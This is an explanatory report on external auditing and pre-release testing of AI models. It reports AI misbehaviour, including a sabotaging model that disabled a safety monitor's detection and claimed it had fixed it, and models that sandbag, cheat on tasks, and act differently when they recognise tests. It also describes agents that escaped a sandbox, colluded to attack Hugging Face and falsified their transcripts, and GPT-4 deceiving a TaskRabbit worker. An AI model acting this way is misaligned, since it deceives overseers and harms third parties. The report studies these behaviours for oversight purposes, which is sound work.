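The first task resembles the bias audits in New York. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on invented data that described each person with five numbers, one of which marked their group. The fairness gap is the difference between the two groups' average predictions, so a model that gives a positive prediction for 60% of one group and 45% of the other has a gap of 0.15. The probe estimated this gap using 4 to 100 queries.

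Deeper access to the model cut the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03. A larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, and more queries cut it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe had at least 10,000 parameters.

This audit needs only the model's outputs, because the gap is the difference between two averages of outputs. The auditor's main problem is sampling. If a model says yes about half the time and the auditor queries it about 50 people from each group, the measured gap has a standard error of about 0.10. With 5,000 people from each group, the standard error falls to about 0.01.

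The evidence that computing power matters here is weaker than it looks. With 100 queries, the probe had to take in 5,450 numbers, and the smallest probes had layers only one neuron wide. Larger probes may do better partly because they can compress the input less. An auditor who averaged the answers instead would need hardly any computing power.

The result also does not mean that outputs are enough for every bias audit. The pymetrics auditors needed internal data to check the effect of missing answers. This experiment had no missing data, and its queries came from the same population the researchers had used to measure the true gap.

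### When the company swaps the answers

An auditor who tests a model through a company's interface relies on the company to return the model's real answers. In the second task, a dishonest developer runs the model on a different input and reports that result as the answer to the auditor's query. A lender, for example, might receive a query about an applicant its model rejects and return the result for a similar applicant the model approves. Auditors in New York already worried about a cruder version, in which the client hands over only favorable records.

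Goyal and colleagues measured success with AUROC, the probability that the probe rates a randomly chosen swapped answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 1.0 means the probe always ranks them correctly, and 0.50 is no better than chance.

Probes that saw only the model's yes or no had an AUROC of about 0.50, regardless of their size or number of queries, because the answer contains no details of the input that produced it. Adding the raw score raised the AUROC by 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer by another 0.06, the middle one by almost nothing, and the first one by 0.05. The first hidden layer probably helps because it is closest to the input and retains details that later layers lose.

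Even with these gains, the average score was only about 0.69, so an auditor would still make many mistakes. The average includes probes that learned from a single query per model and did little better than chance even with full access. Scores improved with more queries per model up to about 100 and changed little after that.

The swap is harder to detect when the developer cheats more carefully. In an earlier version of the experiment, the developer swapped in the nearest input with the opposite answer. The model tends to be unsure about such inputs, so the raw score alone was enough to detect nearly all of them. The researchers then had the developer choose inputs on which the model was about as confident as on the original, which produced the results above. The probe also saw real activations, produced by running the model on the substitute input. A more determined developer could try to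 fake those too. Goyal and colleagues expect this to be harder than flipping an answer, but catching it would require a better probe and consistency checks across many samples.

The AI Act's last-resort rule could work badly in this situation. Swapped answers look normal when only outputs are tested, so a notified body may never have grounds to ask to inspect the model's internals.

### Catching lies

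The third task used four open-weight language models, whose weights anyone can download: Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B. A user asked each model whether a simple statement was true, and a hidden instruction told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. When told to deceive, Llama replied that Bishkek, the capital of Kyrgyzstan, was a type of traditional cuisine. A reply counted as a lie only if the model answered the same question correctly under neutral conditions. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instruction.

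These are the average AUROC scores across the four models, using the largest probe:

| Transcripts available | Reply text only | With word probabilities | With one hidden layer as well | With six hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| 300 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 3,000 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

An auditor with 100 transcripts and access to one hidden layer scored 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 scored by an auditor with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers. The first hidden layer gave nearly all of the benefit. Computing power hardly mattered, and logistic regression, a simple statistical method, did about as well as the best neural probes.

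For Mistral, an auditor with less access can make up for it by labelling more transcripts. The probe scored 0.883 with word probabilities and 3,000 transcripts, about the same as with one hidden layer and only 180 transcripts (0.884). If an auditor needs two minutes to check and label each transcript, a company that withholds that layer increases the labelling time from 6 hours to 100. For Qwen, more transcripts did not make up for the missing layer within the range tested. The probe scored 0.98 with one hidden layer and 100 transcripts, but only 0.88 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layer.

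More varied data might have narrowed that difference. Each model had fewer than 500 statements, and the larger sets of transcripts mostly repeated the same statements in other forms. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence of how much 3,000 different statements would help.

The probes did much worse on kinds of lies they had not been trained on. With all the data and full access, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one of the new tests, a user announced a plan to build a weapon and asked a multiple-choice question, and the model picked a different answer from the one it gave under neutral conditions. Llama's probe scored 0.49 on these lies and Mistral's 0.47, no better than chance.

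More access sometimes lowered the scores. On the weapons questions, scores were highest with word probabilities and fell slightly when the probe also had access to hidden layers. For probes that used hidden layers, more transcripts also lowered the average score on new lies. Goyal and colleagues think the extra detail let a probe specialise in the lies it was trained on, perhaps by picking up traces of the instruction to deceive. An auditor seldom knows beforehand what kind of lie to expect, so 0.67 is probably a better guide to real audits than 0.99.

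These experiments have other limits. Two of the three tasks used tiny classifiers and synthetic data. The researchers always knew the right answers, without which a real auditor could not train such a probe. Someone may invent a better probe, so each score is a lower bound on what an auditor could achieve with the same resources. The study did not test access to weights, training data or company documents, which are important to Casper and colleagues' argument. The researchers recommend that rules specify access, data and computing power together for each type of audit, and their results show how much the best combination can vary.

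### Games with a hidden flaw

Auditing games come closer to a real audit. One team trains a model to have a flaw, and another team tries to find it without knowing what it is. The organisers know the flaw, so they can see what the auditors missed.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* describes an influential game that Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran in 2025. They trained a model with a hidden aim to keep that aim secret. According to Goyal and colleagues, a team with access to the weights and training data found the aim, while a team limited to the API did not. This result directly supports giving auditors deeper access, though the comparison included too few teams to rule out differences in skill. It also doesn't separate the value of the weights from that of the training data.

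People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but AI agents can start afresh each time. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that played the same game many times and found the hidden aim in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on its first ideas. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. The keys to winning were interpretability tools, which translate activations into something an investigator can read, and a search engine for the training data. Anthropic had developed the agent on this same game, so the success rates may be inflated.

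A larger experiment gave less support to looking inside models. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a particular country, and was trained not to confess it. An AI agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses at the behaviour.

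The agent succeeded in 35.5% of its investigations with ordinary chat alone. Its three best tools were all black-box: one made the model continue a piece of raw text, another made it write the user's next message, and the third supplied the opening words of its reply. These tools gave no improvement when used by hand, but success rose to between 51.6% and 58.0% when a second AI model wrote many varied prompts for them. The access was the same, so the improvement came from asking more and better questions.

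White-box tools did worse than these three overall. They helped somewhat with models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, but hardly at all with models that had learned from examples. One tool, which altered the model's activations to make it more honest, lowered the success rate to 22.3%.

These results complicate Casper and colleagues' argument but don't refute it. Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools could produce useful evidence that the agent failed to use, because it ignored the tool, couldn't tell signal from noise, or didn't turn a clue into a hypothesis. A better investigator might do more with the same tools. The experiment also did not include a search of the training data, which had helped greatly in the earlier game. And the three best tools require the auditor to control the raw text that goes into the model, which a chat window doesn't allow.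 A company could grant that control without revealing any weights or activations.

### Hidden abilities and open sabotage

Auditors of the most capable models also worry about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. If it does this on a test of dangerous skills, its developer may release it with too few safeguards. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had one team prepare five models. Two did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three did not sandbag. The team also taught the models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the auditors.

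In their first 160 working hours, the auditors could read transcripts, try prompts and inspect activations, but could not train the models. They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two that were sandbagging and wrongly flagging all three that were not. They then had another 80 hours and permission to train the models, and classified two correctly. Tossing a coin for each model would get 2.5 right on average.

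The improvement from one to two is weak evidence for the value of training access, because the auditors also had more time with the same models. Much clearer evidence came from training the models on a single correct answer to a test question, which restored the full ability of every sandbagging model. This also raised the scores of some models that weren't sandbagging, so the auditors couldn't identify the sandbaggers from the improvement alone. But an auditor who wants to know how dangerous a model could be needs to measure its full ability, and doesn't have to know whether the model was hiding it.

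Taylor and colleagues caution that a password is a simple stand-in for deliberate concealment. If a model hides its abilities for reasons of its own, those abilities might be harder to draw out, though the concealment might also be easier to detect if the model writes out its plans while reasoning.

The auditors did much better in a game where the models made no effort to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two harmless ones. When asked to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, one saboteur disabled its detection functions and reported that it had fixed the problem. An automated agent generated about 2,100 test conversations, and a researcher then had two hours to judge the five models and identified all of them correctly.

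The agent's summaries and scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs. It had judged individual conversations well, but averaging the scores over thousands of conversations hid the incriminating ones. The researcher found the saboteurs by reading the highest-scoring conversations. Anthropic was testing its own procedure on its own models, so the game is weak evidence of how well an outsider would do.

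One of those conversations shows why an auditor's access to a model's reasoning matters. A supposed employee pressed a saboteur model to release another model without authorisation, and the saboteur correctly refused. The refusal alone would have reassured an auditor, but the reasoning contained references to a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic, and to the possibility that the request was a test and that refusing would win trust for later.

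Good behaviour in an audit can be meaningless if the model recognises that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Information about how customers use a model can make tests more realistic. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave an automated auditor standing instructions, tool descriptions and code from real deployments. This raised the tests' average realism score, which measures how hard they are to distinguish from real use, from 4.6% to 32.8%. The rate at which the models cheated on their tasks did not change significantly, but the added realism gives a reader more reason to trust that result.

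Nearly all of these experiments used either open-weight models or Anthropic's own. Casper and colleagues were therefore only partly right to predict that limited access would hold back better methods. Outsiders could develop methods on open models but could not check how well those methods work on the closed models that auditors most need to examine.

### Why companies refuse, and how to protect their secrets

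AI companies resist giving access because they fear exposing trade secrets and personal information, and because a stolen model could help competitors or criminals. Goyal and colleagues observe that even an ordinary API carries some of this risk, because outsiders can use it to work out features of a model's design, extract parts of its training data, or train a cheaper model to imitate it.

Security measures can reduce these risks but not a company's fear of embarrassment or lawsuits, so Casper and colleagues expect companies to limit access unless the law requires more.

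The risk of leaks is easier to manage. A company can keep the weights on its own servers and let auditors submit programs that run on the model and return only the results. It can also give auditors a mock model and mock data for developing their tests, then run the finished tests on the real ones. Contracts can forbid auditors from disclosing what they learn, as they do in financial auditing. Casper and colleagues argue that employees may pose a greater risk of leaks than auditors, since AI companies regularly hire researchers from one another.

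It isn't always obvious what is safe to share. A small subset of a model's weights is unlikely to reveal much, but some calculations that combine weights with activations could let an outsider reconstruct the model. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest a process for settling disputes about particular requests. They think nobody yet knows how to build an interface that is both secure and flexible enough for a rigorous audit.

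The lie detection results suggest that a company could sometimes satisfy an auditor by sharing very little data. For each reply, the probe received only 256 numbers per hidden layer, a scrambled summary of between 5,120 and 8,192 activations. The company could calculate that summary itself and keep everything else private. But the auditor would then have to trust the company to provide the real summary, which a dishonest company could swap for a fake just as it could swap the answers.

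Auditors can avoid some of this dependence by running the model themselves in a secure room on the company's premises. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear facilities on site and employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. Anthropic and OpenAI began admitting a few outside evaluators to their internal systems in late 2026. Even an auditor in a secure room needs a way to confirm that the model there is the one customers use.

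## Outside testing of AI models shortly before release

Researchers can study an open-weight model on their own computers, but they need the developer's permission to examine an unreleased commercial model. Since about 2023, several AI companies have given outside testers access to nearly finished models for a few days or weeks before release. The testers include METR, a US non-profit that measures what AI systems can do without human help; Apollo Research, which tests models for deception; and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

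Outside testers depend heavily on developers inviting them. METR's page *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026. METR worked in partnership with the developer on 12 of them, and the other three covered open-weight Chinese models, DeepSeek and Qwen.

### How an engagement works

METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in a fairly typical way. The two organisations first agreed to limit the work to AI research and development. METR would look at whether the model could dramatically speed up research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR takes no payment for such work, although companies give it free use of their models.

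Anthropic then opened access through an API for 10 business days, and METR ran five tasks. One was a restricted version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. Another tested reasoning about conceptual arguments.

METR drafted a summary, Anthropic had the chance to review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. Anthropic included the summary in the model's system card, the report a developer publishes about a new model. Most readers therefore read METR's conclusions in a short passage of a long company document.

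METR said it was not checking whether Anthropic had complied with any threshold in Anthropic's own policies, and that it had not assessed the model's alignment (roughly, whether the model pursues the goals its developers intended). Because METR had no criteria to judge against, its work was an evaluation and not an audit in ISO's sense, and it did not amount to outside approval of the release.

### GPT-4 and Claude Mythos 5.1

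OpenAI's GPT-4 was one of the first models to go through this process. OpenAI gave early access to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose evaluation team later became METR. ARC tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new computers, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. It connected the model to a simple program that let it run code, and set it tasks such as installing a language model on a new server. In one test, the model needed a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that keeps automated programs out of websites, and it told a worker on the job site TaskRabbit that it had a vision impairment. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* reports ARC's preliminary finding that GPT-4 was ineffective at surviving and spreading on its own.

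In September 2026, METR (2026) published its summary of a test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1. The two engagements compare as follows:

| | GPT-4, 2023 | Claude Mythos 5.1, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Not stated | 10 business days |
| Model supplied | Several early versions, but not the final one | Mythos 5.1 before release |
| Access | Use of the model, without fine-tuning (further training) | Use through an API, with the model's reasoning visible |
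| Information from the company | Not described | Scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff |
| Publication | OpenAI described the results in its system card, and ARC published its own report | METR drafted a summary, which Anthropic could edit and METR approved |

The biggest change is that METR based its assessment of Mythos 5.1 mainly on information from Anthropic and on earlier trends, and used its own tests as a supplement. This approach let METR consider far more evidence than it could have produced in ten days. But Anthropic had produced most of the new evidence, and a tester can't rerun 212 benchmarks in that time to check the scores.

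ARC had tested GPT-4 without access to the final version. METR's researchers later found in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) that the released version completed a few more tasks than the early one. By June 2026 OpenAI was giving METR the final version of a new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which corrected the fault in that engagement.

OpenAI acknowledged in 2023 that ARC had been unable to fine-tune GPT-4, and METR's list of what OpenAI supplied for GPT-5.6 Sol does not include fine-tuning either. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classifies access as black-box even when testers can read the model's reasoning or use a version without its safety training. By that scheme, METR still had black-box access three years after GPT-4. Casper and colleagues feared this would happen,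 though companies' unchanged worries about leaks, rather than precedent, could explain it.

Outside testers now get somewhat more time. Charnock and colleagues report that testers had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. In September 2026, METR had 10 business days with two Claude models. The EU's Code of Practice considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. Because METR was only one source of evidence about these models, its ten days do not prove that Anthropic fell short of the Code, but they limited what METR could find. According to Charnock and colleagues, testers with three weeks or less can usually find obvious problems but lack the time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, likewise concludes that METR, Apollo and the US government's testing centre, CAISI, lack the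 time and access for rigorous tests.

### A measurement spoiled by cheating

More days would not have solved METR's main problem with GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task, in hours of work for a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. On these tasks, METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted such attempts:

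| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR did not regard any of these numbers as a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's own safety policy. It relied on the long-term trend in AI progress and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. The conclusion may well be right, but it is therefore not a fully independent check on OpenAI.

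A non-disclosure agreement also required METR to get OpenAI's approval before publishing its post. The two had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and METR said it had not changed its conclusions or tone because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on non-public information. METR therefore warned that the public should not treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". It still supported the arrangement as a way to try out third-party testing before anyone builds a formal system.

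METR had used the same words about its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, published in November 2025, mentioning a "standard NDA" and saying that the post required "review and approval" by a company team. METR's notes on the two Claude models also match each other word for word, but the terms they describe differ from OpenAI's. The repeated wording is fairly good evidence that each company reuses its arrangements from one model to the next, but weaker evidence about the contracts, which are private.

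### Harm before release and outside the model

The engagements so far all looked at a model that was about to reach customers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (29 September 2026) gives three reasons why testing the final version is not enough.

A model can do harm inside the company long before release. Developers use new models for their own research, often giving them more freedom than a customer would, and Apollo gives the example of a misaligned model that interferes with the training of its successor. Testing shortly before release can't prevent harm that has already happened. Apollo argues that such testing could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

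The risk also depends on the company's procedures. Suppose two companies use the same model to write code. One monitors every session and investigates each warning within an hour, while the other monitors half and reads the warnings at the end of the month. Any test of the model alone would give both companies the same result, although the second is much more likely to miss an attempt at sabotage.

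METR ran into this limit with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI told METR about internal incidents, including some in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR found this partly reassuring because OpenAI had caught and reported the misbehaviour. But it said it could become more worried if a future model showed much less misbehaviour, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. Fewer incidents could result from a safer model or a worse monitoring system, and METR wrote that a traditional pre-release evaluation cannot distinguish between the two.

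Testing earlier brings back the problem ARC had with GPT-4, because the developer may keep changing the model afterwards. UK AISI has proposed testing at several points instead. Testers would return when a model passes the previous best scores during training, and again after release if the developer adds something important, such as web search or a longer memory for text. This would solve much of the timing problem, but it would give more work to testers who are already short of time, and they still would not know whether anybody reads their warnings.

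### When a model recognises the test

The third limit Apollo describes is evaluation awareness. A model that picks up signs of a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, which matters most when testers want to know how the model tends to behave.

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the auditing organisation AVERI, describes an experiment on how thoughts about being tested affect the behaviour of OpenAI's o3. The researchers edited the model's written reasoning and measured its rate of "covert actions", in which a model secretly works against its instructions. When they removed thoughts about being tested, the rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. In the reverse experiment, they inserted such thoughts and the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Because the researchers changed the reasoning themselves, these results are much better evidence of cause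 than a correlation would be.

An auditor who relied on the 13.2% figure would have understated the problem by almost half. The 24.2% figure does not predict the rate in ordinary use either, because researchers design these tests to elicit misbehavior.

In 2026, Anthropic examined the activations of Claude Mythos Preview for signs that it recognised a test. It found unspoken awareness in 6.5% of cases, whereas the model mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test in only 0.8%. Someone who could read the reasoning but not the activations would have missed most of the awareness that Anthropic found.

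As a hypothetical example, suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model would sabotage its developer when unobserved. A harmless model always passes the auditor's tests, while a saboteur that can't recognise a test passes 5% of the time. If the model passes, the chance that it is a saboteur falls to about 0.6% (0.005 ÷ 0.905). But if a saboteur would recognise most of the tests and pass 90% of the time, the chance after a pass is still about 9% (0.09 ÷ 0.99), so the auditor has learned almost nothing.

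Misbehavior during a test is evidence of a problem even if the model suspected it was being tested. Evaluation awareness therefore mainly weakens reassuring results, which are the ones a company wants to publish with a new model.

Apollo recommends that testers assume models are always aware of being tested and that this awareness affects every black-box result. Anthropic's figures for Mythos Preview don't support so broad an assumption, since it found no sign of awareness in more than 90% of cases. But its method may have missed some instances, and detecting a test is most useful to a model that is hiding something. The data support a good part of Apollo's recommendation, though there is reason to check it against them because Apollo's business is testing models and it would benefit from deeper access.

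Models may also behave differently depending on who is testing them. In August 2026 the non-profit lab Transluce reported that models gave somewhat more cautious answers on the same task when they believed they were talking to an AI company's employee, though the effects were small on average. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, said older models sometimes revealed in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but that this was no longer visible in newer ones.

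Developers have one promising countermeasure, which is to suppress the activations linked to recognising a test so that the model will treat the test as real. When Anthropic did this in two of its models, some kinds of misbehaviour increased. Apollo wants outside testers to have the same tool whenever the company's own staff use it.

### Severe risks and neglected harms

The range of harms that outsiders test before release has narrowed since GPT-4. According to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI recruited experts from August 2022 on chemistry, biological risk, cybersecurity and nuclear risk, as well as fairness, law, education and healthcare. The testing found evidence of social bias. For example, some versions of GPT-4 hedged when asked whether women should be allowed to vote. OpenAI admitted that its choice of experts probably favoured the risks that academics and AI companies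 already had in mind, and that most of the experts had ties to English-speaking Western countries.

By 2026 outside testers had come to focus on biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. One sign of this change appears in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), for which Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues looked for evaluations of seven subjects, from bias to carbon emissions. They checked the reports of METR, Apollo and AISI but left them out of their data because those testers worked on other subjects, such as biosecurity.

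Reuel and colleagues scored 186 reports that developers had published with their models, and 248 sources that appeared after release, most of them by third parties. A score of 0 meant that a report did not evaluate a given subject, such as bias, and a 3 meant that it gave enough detail for a reader to understand the result. Developers' evaluations averaged 0.77 and third parties' averaged 2.64. Part of that gap probably comes from how the researchers found third-party papers. They searched for each subject, so a paper on bias was bound to contain something about bias, while a developer's report could score zero on every subject it left out. The scores also measure how much a report discloses, not how good the testing was.

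The developers' scores are more useful for comparing subjects. These are the averages for three companies that make frontier models:

| Subject | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 1.22 | 2.00 | 1.47 |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 1.33 | 2.00 | 1.29 |
| Unequal performance between groups | 0.67 | 1.33 | 1.18 |
| Environmental costs | 0.00 | 1.13 | 0.29 |
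| Privacy | 0.11 | 1.27 | 0.47 |
| Financial costs | 0.22 | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| Working conditions of data labellers and moderators | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.24 |

Reporting on environmental costs has fallen sharply across the industry, from an average of 2.25 for the four models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for the eleven released in the same quarter of 2025. Developers evidently knew how to report these costs, so the fall can't be due to a lack of methods. The trend in reporting on bias is less clear. Reuel and colleagues describe a decline, but the quarterly average rose from 0.32 to 1.09 in the last quarter they covered.

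They also interviewed ten people from organisations that develop models. One said that companies downplayed bias because of the political climate, and another that the environment had become "a touchy subject". Sensitive content got more attention because an offensive answer can embarrass a company. These explanations fit the scores, but ten anonymous interviews can't establish why a whole industry behaves this way.

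Outside testers have about ten days and few qualified staff. If they have time for only five tasks, it makes sense to test for dangers that can't wait until after release. A model that helps someone make a biological weapon could cause deaths that no later correction would undo. A biased model does harm too, but researchers can measure the bias through the public API after release, and the developer can then retrain the model, as Microsoft and IBM did after *Gender Shades*.

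This reply justifies testing for bias and offensive content later, provided that someone does the tests and the developer responds. It works less well for energy use and the treatment of data labellers, which nobody can measure through an API before or after release because only the developer has the information. METR already sends companies a questionnaire before release, and adding a few questions would take hardly any testing time. METR may not have the expertise to judge the answers, but it or another tester could at least publish them. The shortage of testing days therefore doesn't explain why these subjects are missing. A more likely reason is that companies' safety policies set thresholds for severe harms and the testers' agreements cover the same harms.

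### The industry's view of outside assessment

Those safety policies are the starting point for Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report of 4 August 2025 by an association of leading AI developers. It describes what its members do or have considered, without setting a standard. The developer's own staff first assess whether a model has reached a dangerous level of ability, such as being able to help substantially with a biological weapon, and then whether the safeguards are good enough. Outsiders can contribute to both stages in three ways:

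| Function | What the outsider does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | Checks the developer's tests and reasoning | Repeats a test in which a model scored just below a danger threshold |
| Robustness | Applies different methods to the same safety claims | Tries to get past the safeguards as an attacker would |
| Supplementation | Adds expertise or staff that the developer lacks | A biosecurity specialist designs a test for the company to use |

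Confirmation comes closest to an audit, because the assessor compares a claim with the evidence for it. The Forum includes checks for some common reasoning errors, such as treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety, an error that evaluation awareness makes more likely. Supplementation can greatly improve a company's testing, but it is closer to consultancy and gives outsiders little independent assurance. The Forum also allows company staff to do some robustness work if they are sufficiently independent of the original testing team. This may be useful, but it is not third-party assessment under any definition used by writers on audits.

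The Forum wants the depth of outside assessment to depend on the risk. A limited confirmation may be enough for a model far below the danger thresholds, while one near them may need independent tests as well. This is a sensible way to use scarce testers. But the developer's own assessment determines how close the model is to a threshold, so an error in it could also lead the developer to ask for too little outside checking.

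The Forum and Apollo disagree about how much access outside testers should get. The Forum recommends giving assessors "only the minimum information necessary" and protecting training data and weights. Apollo wants outsiders to have the same kinds of access as the company's own testers unless the company can show that the outsiders don't need it. Under the Forum's principle, the tester must instead explain why it needs the model's activations, which is difficult because a tester can rarely prove in advance that it will find something there.

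They also disagree about timing. The Forum considers open-ended tests most valuable on models that are released or ready for release, because faults in an unfinished version may never reach a customer. That is reasonable if the aim is to protect customers, but an unfinished model can still harm the company building it or others outside. In September 2026, GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* still described outside testing as mostly done through external interfaces before release, though by then the heads of some companies had promised to let evaluators work inside the companies with access like that of staff.

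## The outside investigation of the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model harmed Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, using a set of exercises called ExploitGym, and had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. The test ran many agents at once, each meant to work alone on its own task. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its test. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible.

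OpenAI then let three outside researchers study what the agents had done. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, was working under contract to METR. They published their findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). In late November, Goyal and colleagues described this as the only external investigation of the incident.

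### The terms

On 29 July the investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions:

- Which models took part, and did OpenAI use them for anything besides testing?
- What instructions did the agents have?
- What did they do, and in what order?
- How did their reasoning develop?
- Did they try to conceal their actions?
- Did they work together, and how?
- Did ExploitGym itself contribute to the misbehaviour?

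The investigation's first six questions resemble those METR had earlier published as the ones it would want to answer after such an incident. OpenAI asked for the seventh question.

OpenAI also set the period the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July. It chose the start date because an agent gained administrator rights over an internal system that day, and the end date because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened that day. The scope excluded agents' use of unauthorised message boards in training, which had been going on since May, and their compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July.

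As in METR's other work, the investigators took no fee but used the company's models for free. They could ask OpenAI for data but could not retrieve it from its systems themselves. They also could not run the main model, an internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model and that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators therefore could not repeat the test with different instructions to see whether the behaviour changed.

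OpenAI had a contractual right to redact anything from the published report that was not already public, except the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed only thirty of the more than one hundred verbatim passages of the agents' reasoning in the private version, and removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model. METR's agreement over GPT-5.6 Sol had also let OpenAI keep non-public information out. This time, the report opened with a statement of whether OpenAI had removed anything important without letting the investigators describe the gap, and they wrote that it had not. Readers have to trust the investigators' judgement of what was important, but a statement like this at least lets them recognise a heavily cut report.

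### From two days to six

OpenAI first planned for two days on its premises. It then invited the investigators back twice, because they kept reporting that their evidence was incomplete:

| Visit | Transcripts of agents' work | Message board entries | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30–31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | About 150,000, then 1.2 million late on the last day | Too uncertain for confident conclusions |
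| 5–6 August | About 285 | 1.2 million | Transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity related to the attack |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | 1.2 million | Transcripts covered a little over 90% of message board activity |

Most of the 1.2 million entries were fragments of files. Put together, they amounted to more than 70,000 messages and files.

The percentages come from a random sample of 100 messages. The investigators had AI agents search the transcripts for the writer of each one. On the last visit, the agents identified the writer of 99 messages and the exact action behind 93. Allowing for sampling error, this suggests that the writer could be identified for about 95% or more of all messages. The check let Wijk and colleagues measure how much OpenAI's selection had left out, and OpenAI then supplied most of what was missing. The pymetrics auditors had to trust the company's selection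 of notebooks.

The extra days changed the findings. On the third visit, the investigators learned that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts, which an earlier search for deception had missed. They also discovered that they had mistaken the name of one important agent for a phase of a project. A report based on the original two days would have included that mistake and missed the falsification.

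### Analysis by a model that had taken part

Three people could not have read all of this material. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, which are pieces of text averaging about three-quarters of an English word. Even at one million tokens each, 1,300 transcripts would come to nearly a billion words. Three people reading eight hours a day at 250 words a minute would need more than seven years to finish them.

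Wijk and colleagues had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. The same model ran about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators described twelve kinds of behaviour to look for, such as deceiving humans or helping other agents. For each one, the model went through every transcript, listed the relevant passages and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other agents read the highest-rated passages and some random ones, then wrote up their conclusions. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators checked what they could by hand, but acknowledged that they had to defer to the analysis substantially.

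They estimated that this used about $400,000 worth of model time, which OpenAI supplied free. OpenAI also raised their rate limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. Few outside auditors could afford this much model time, which supports Goyal and colleagues' argument that rules on audits should cover computing power as well as access.

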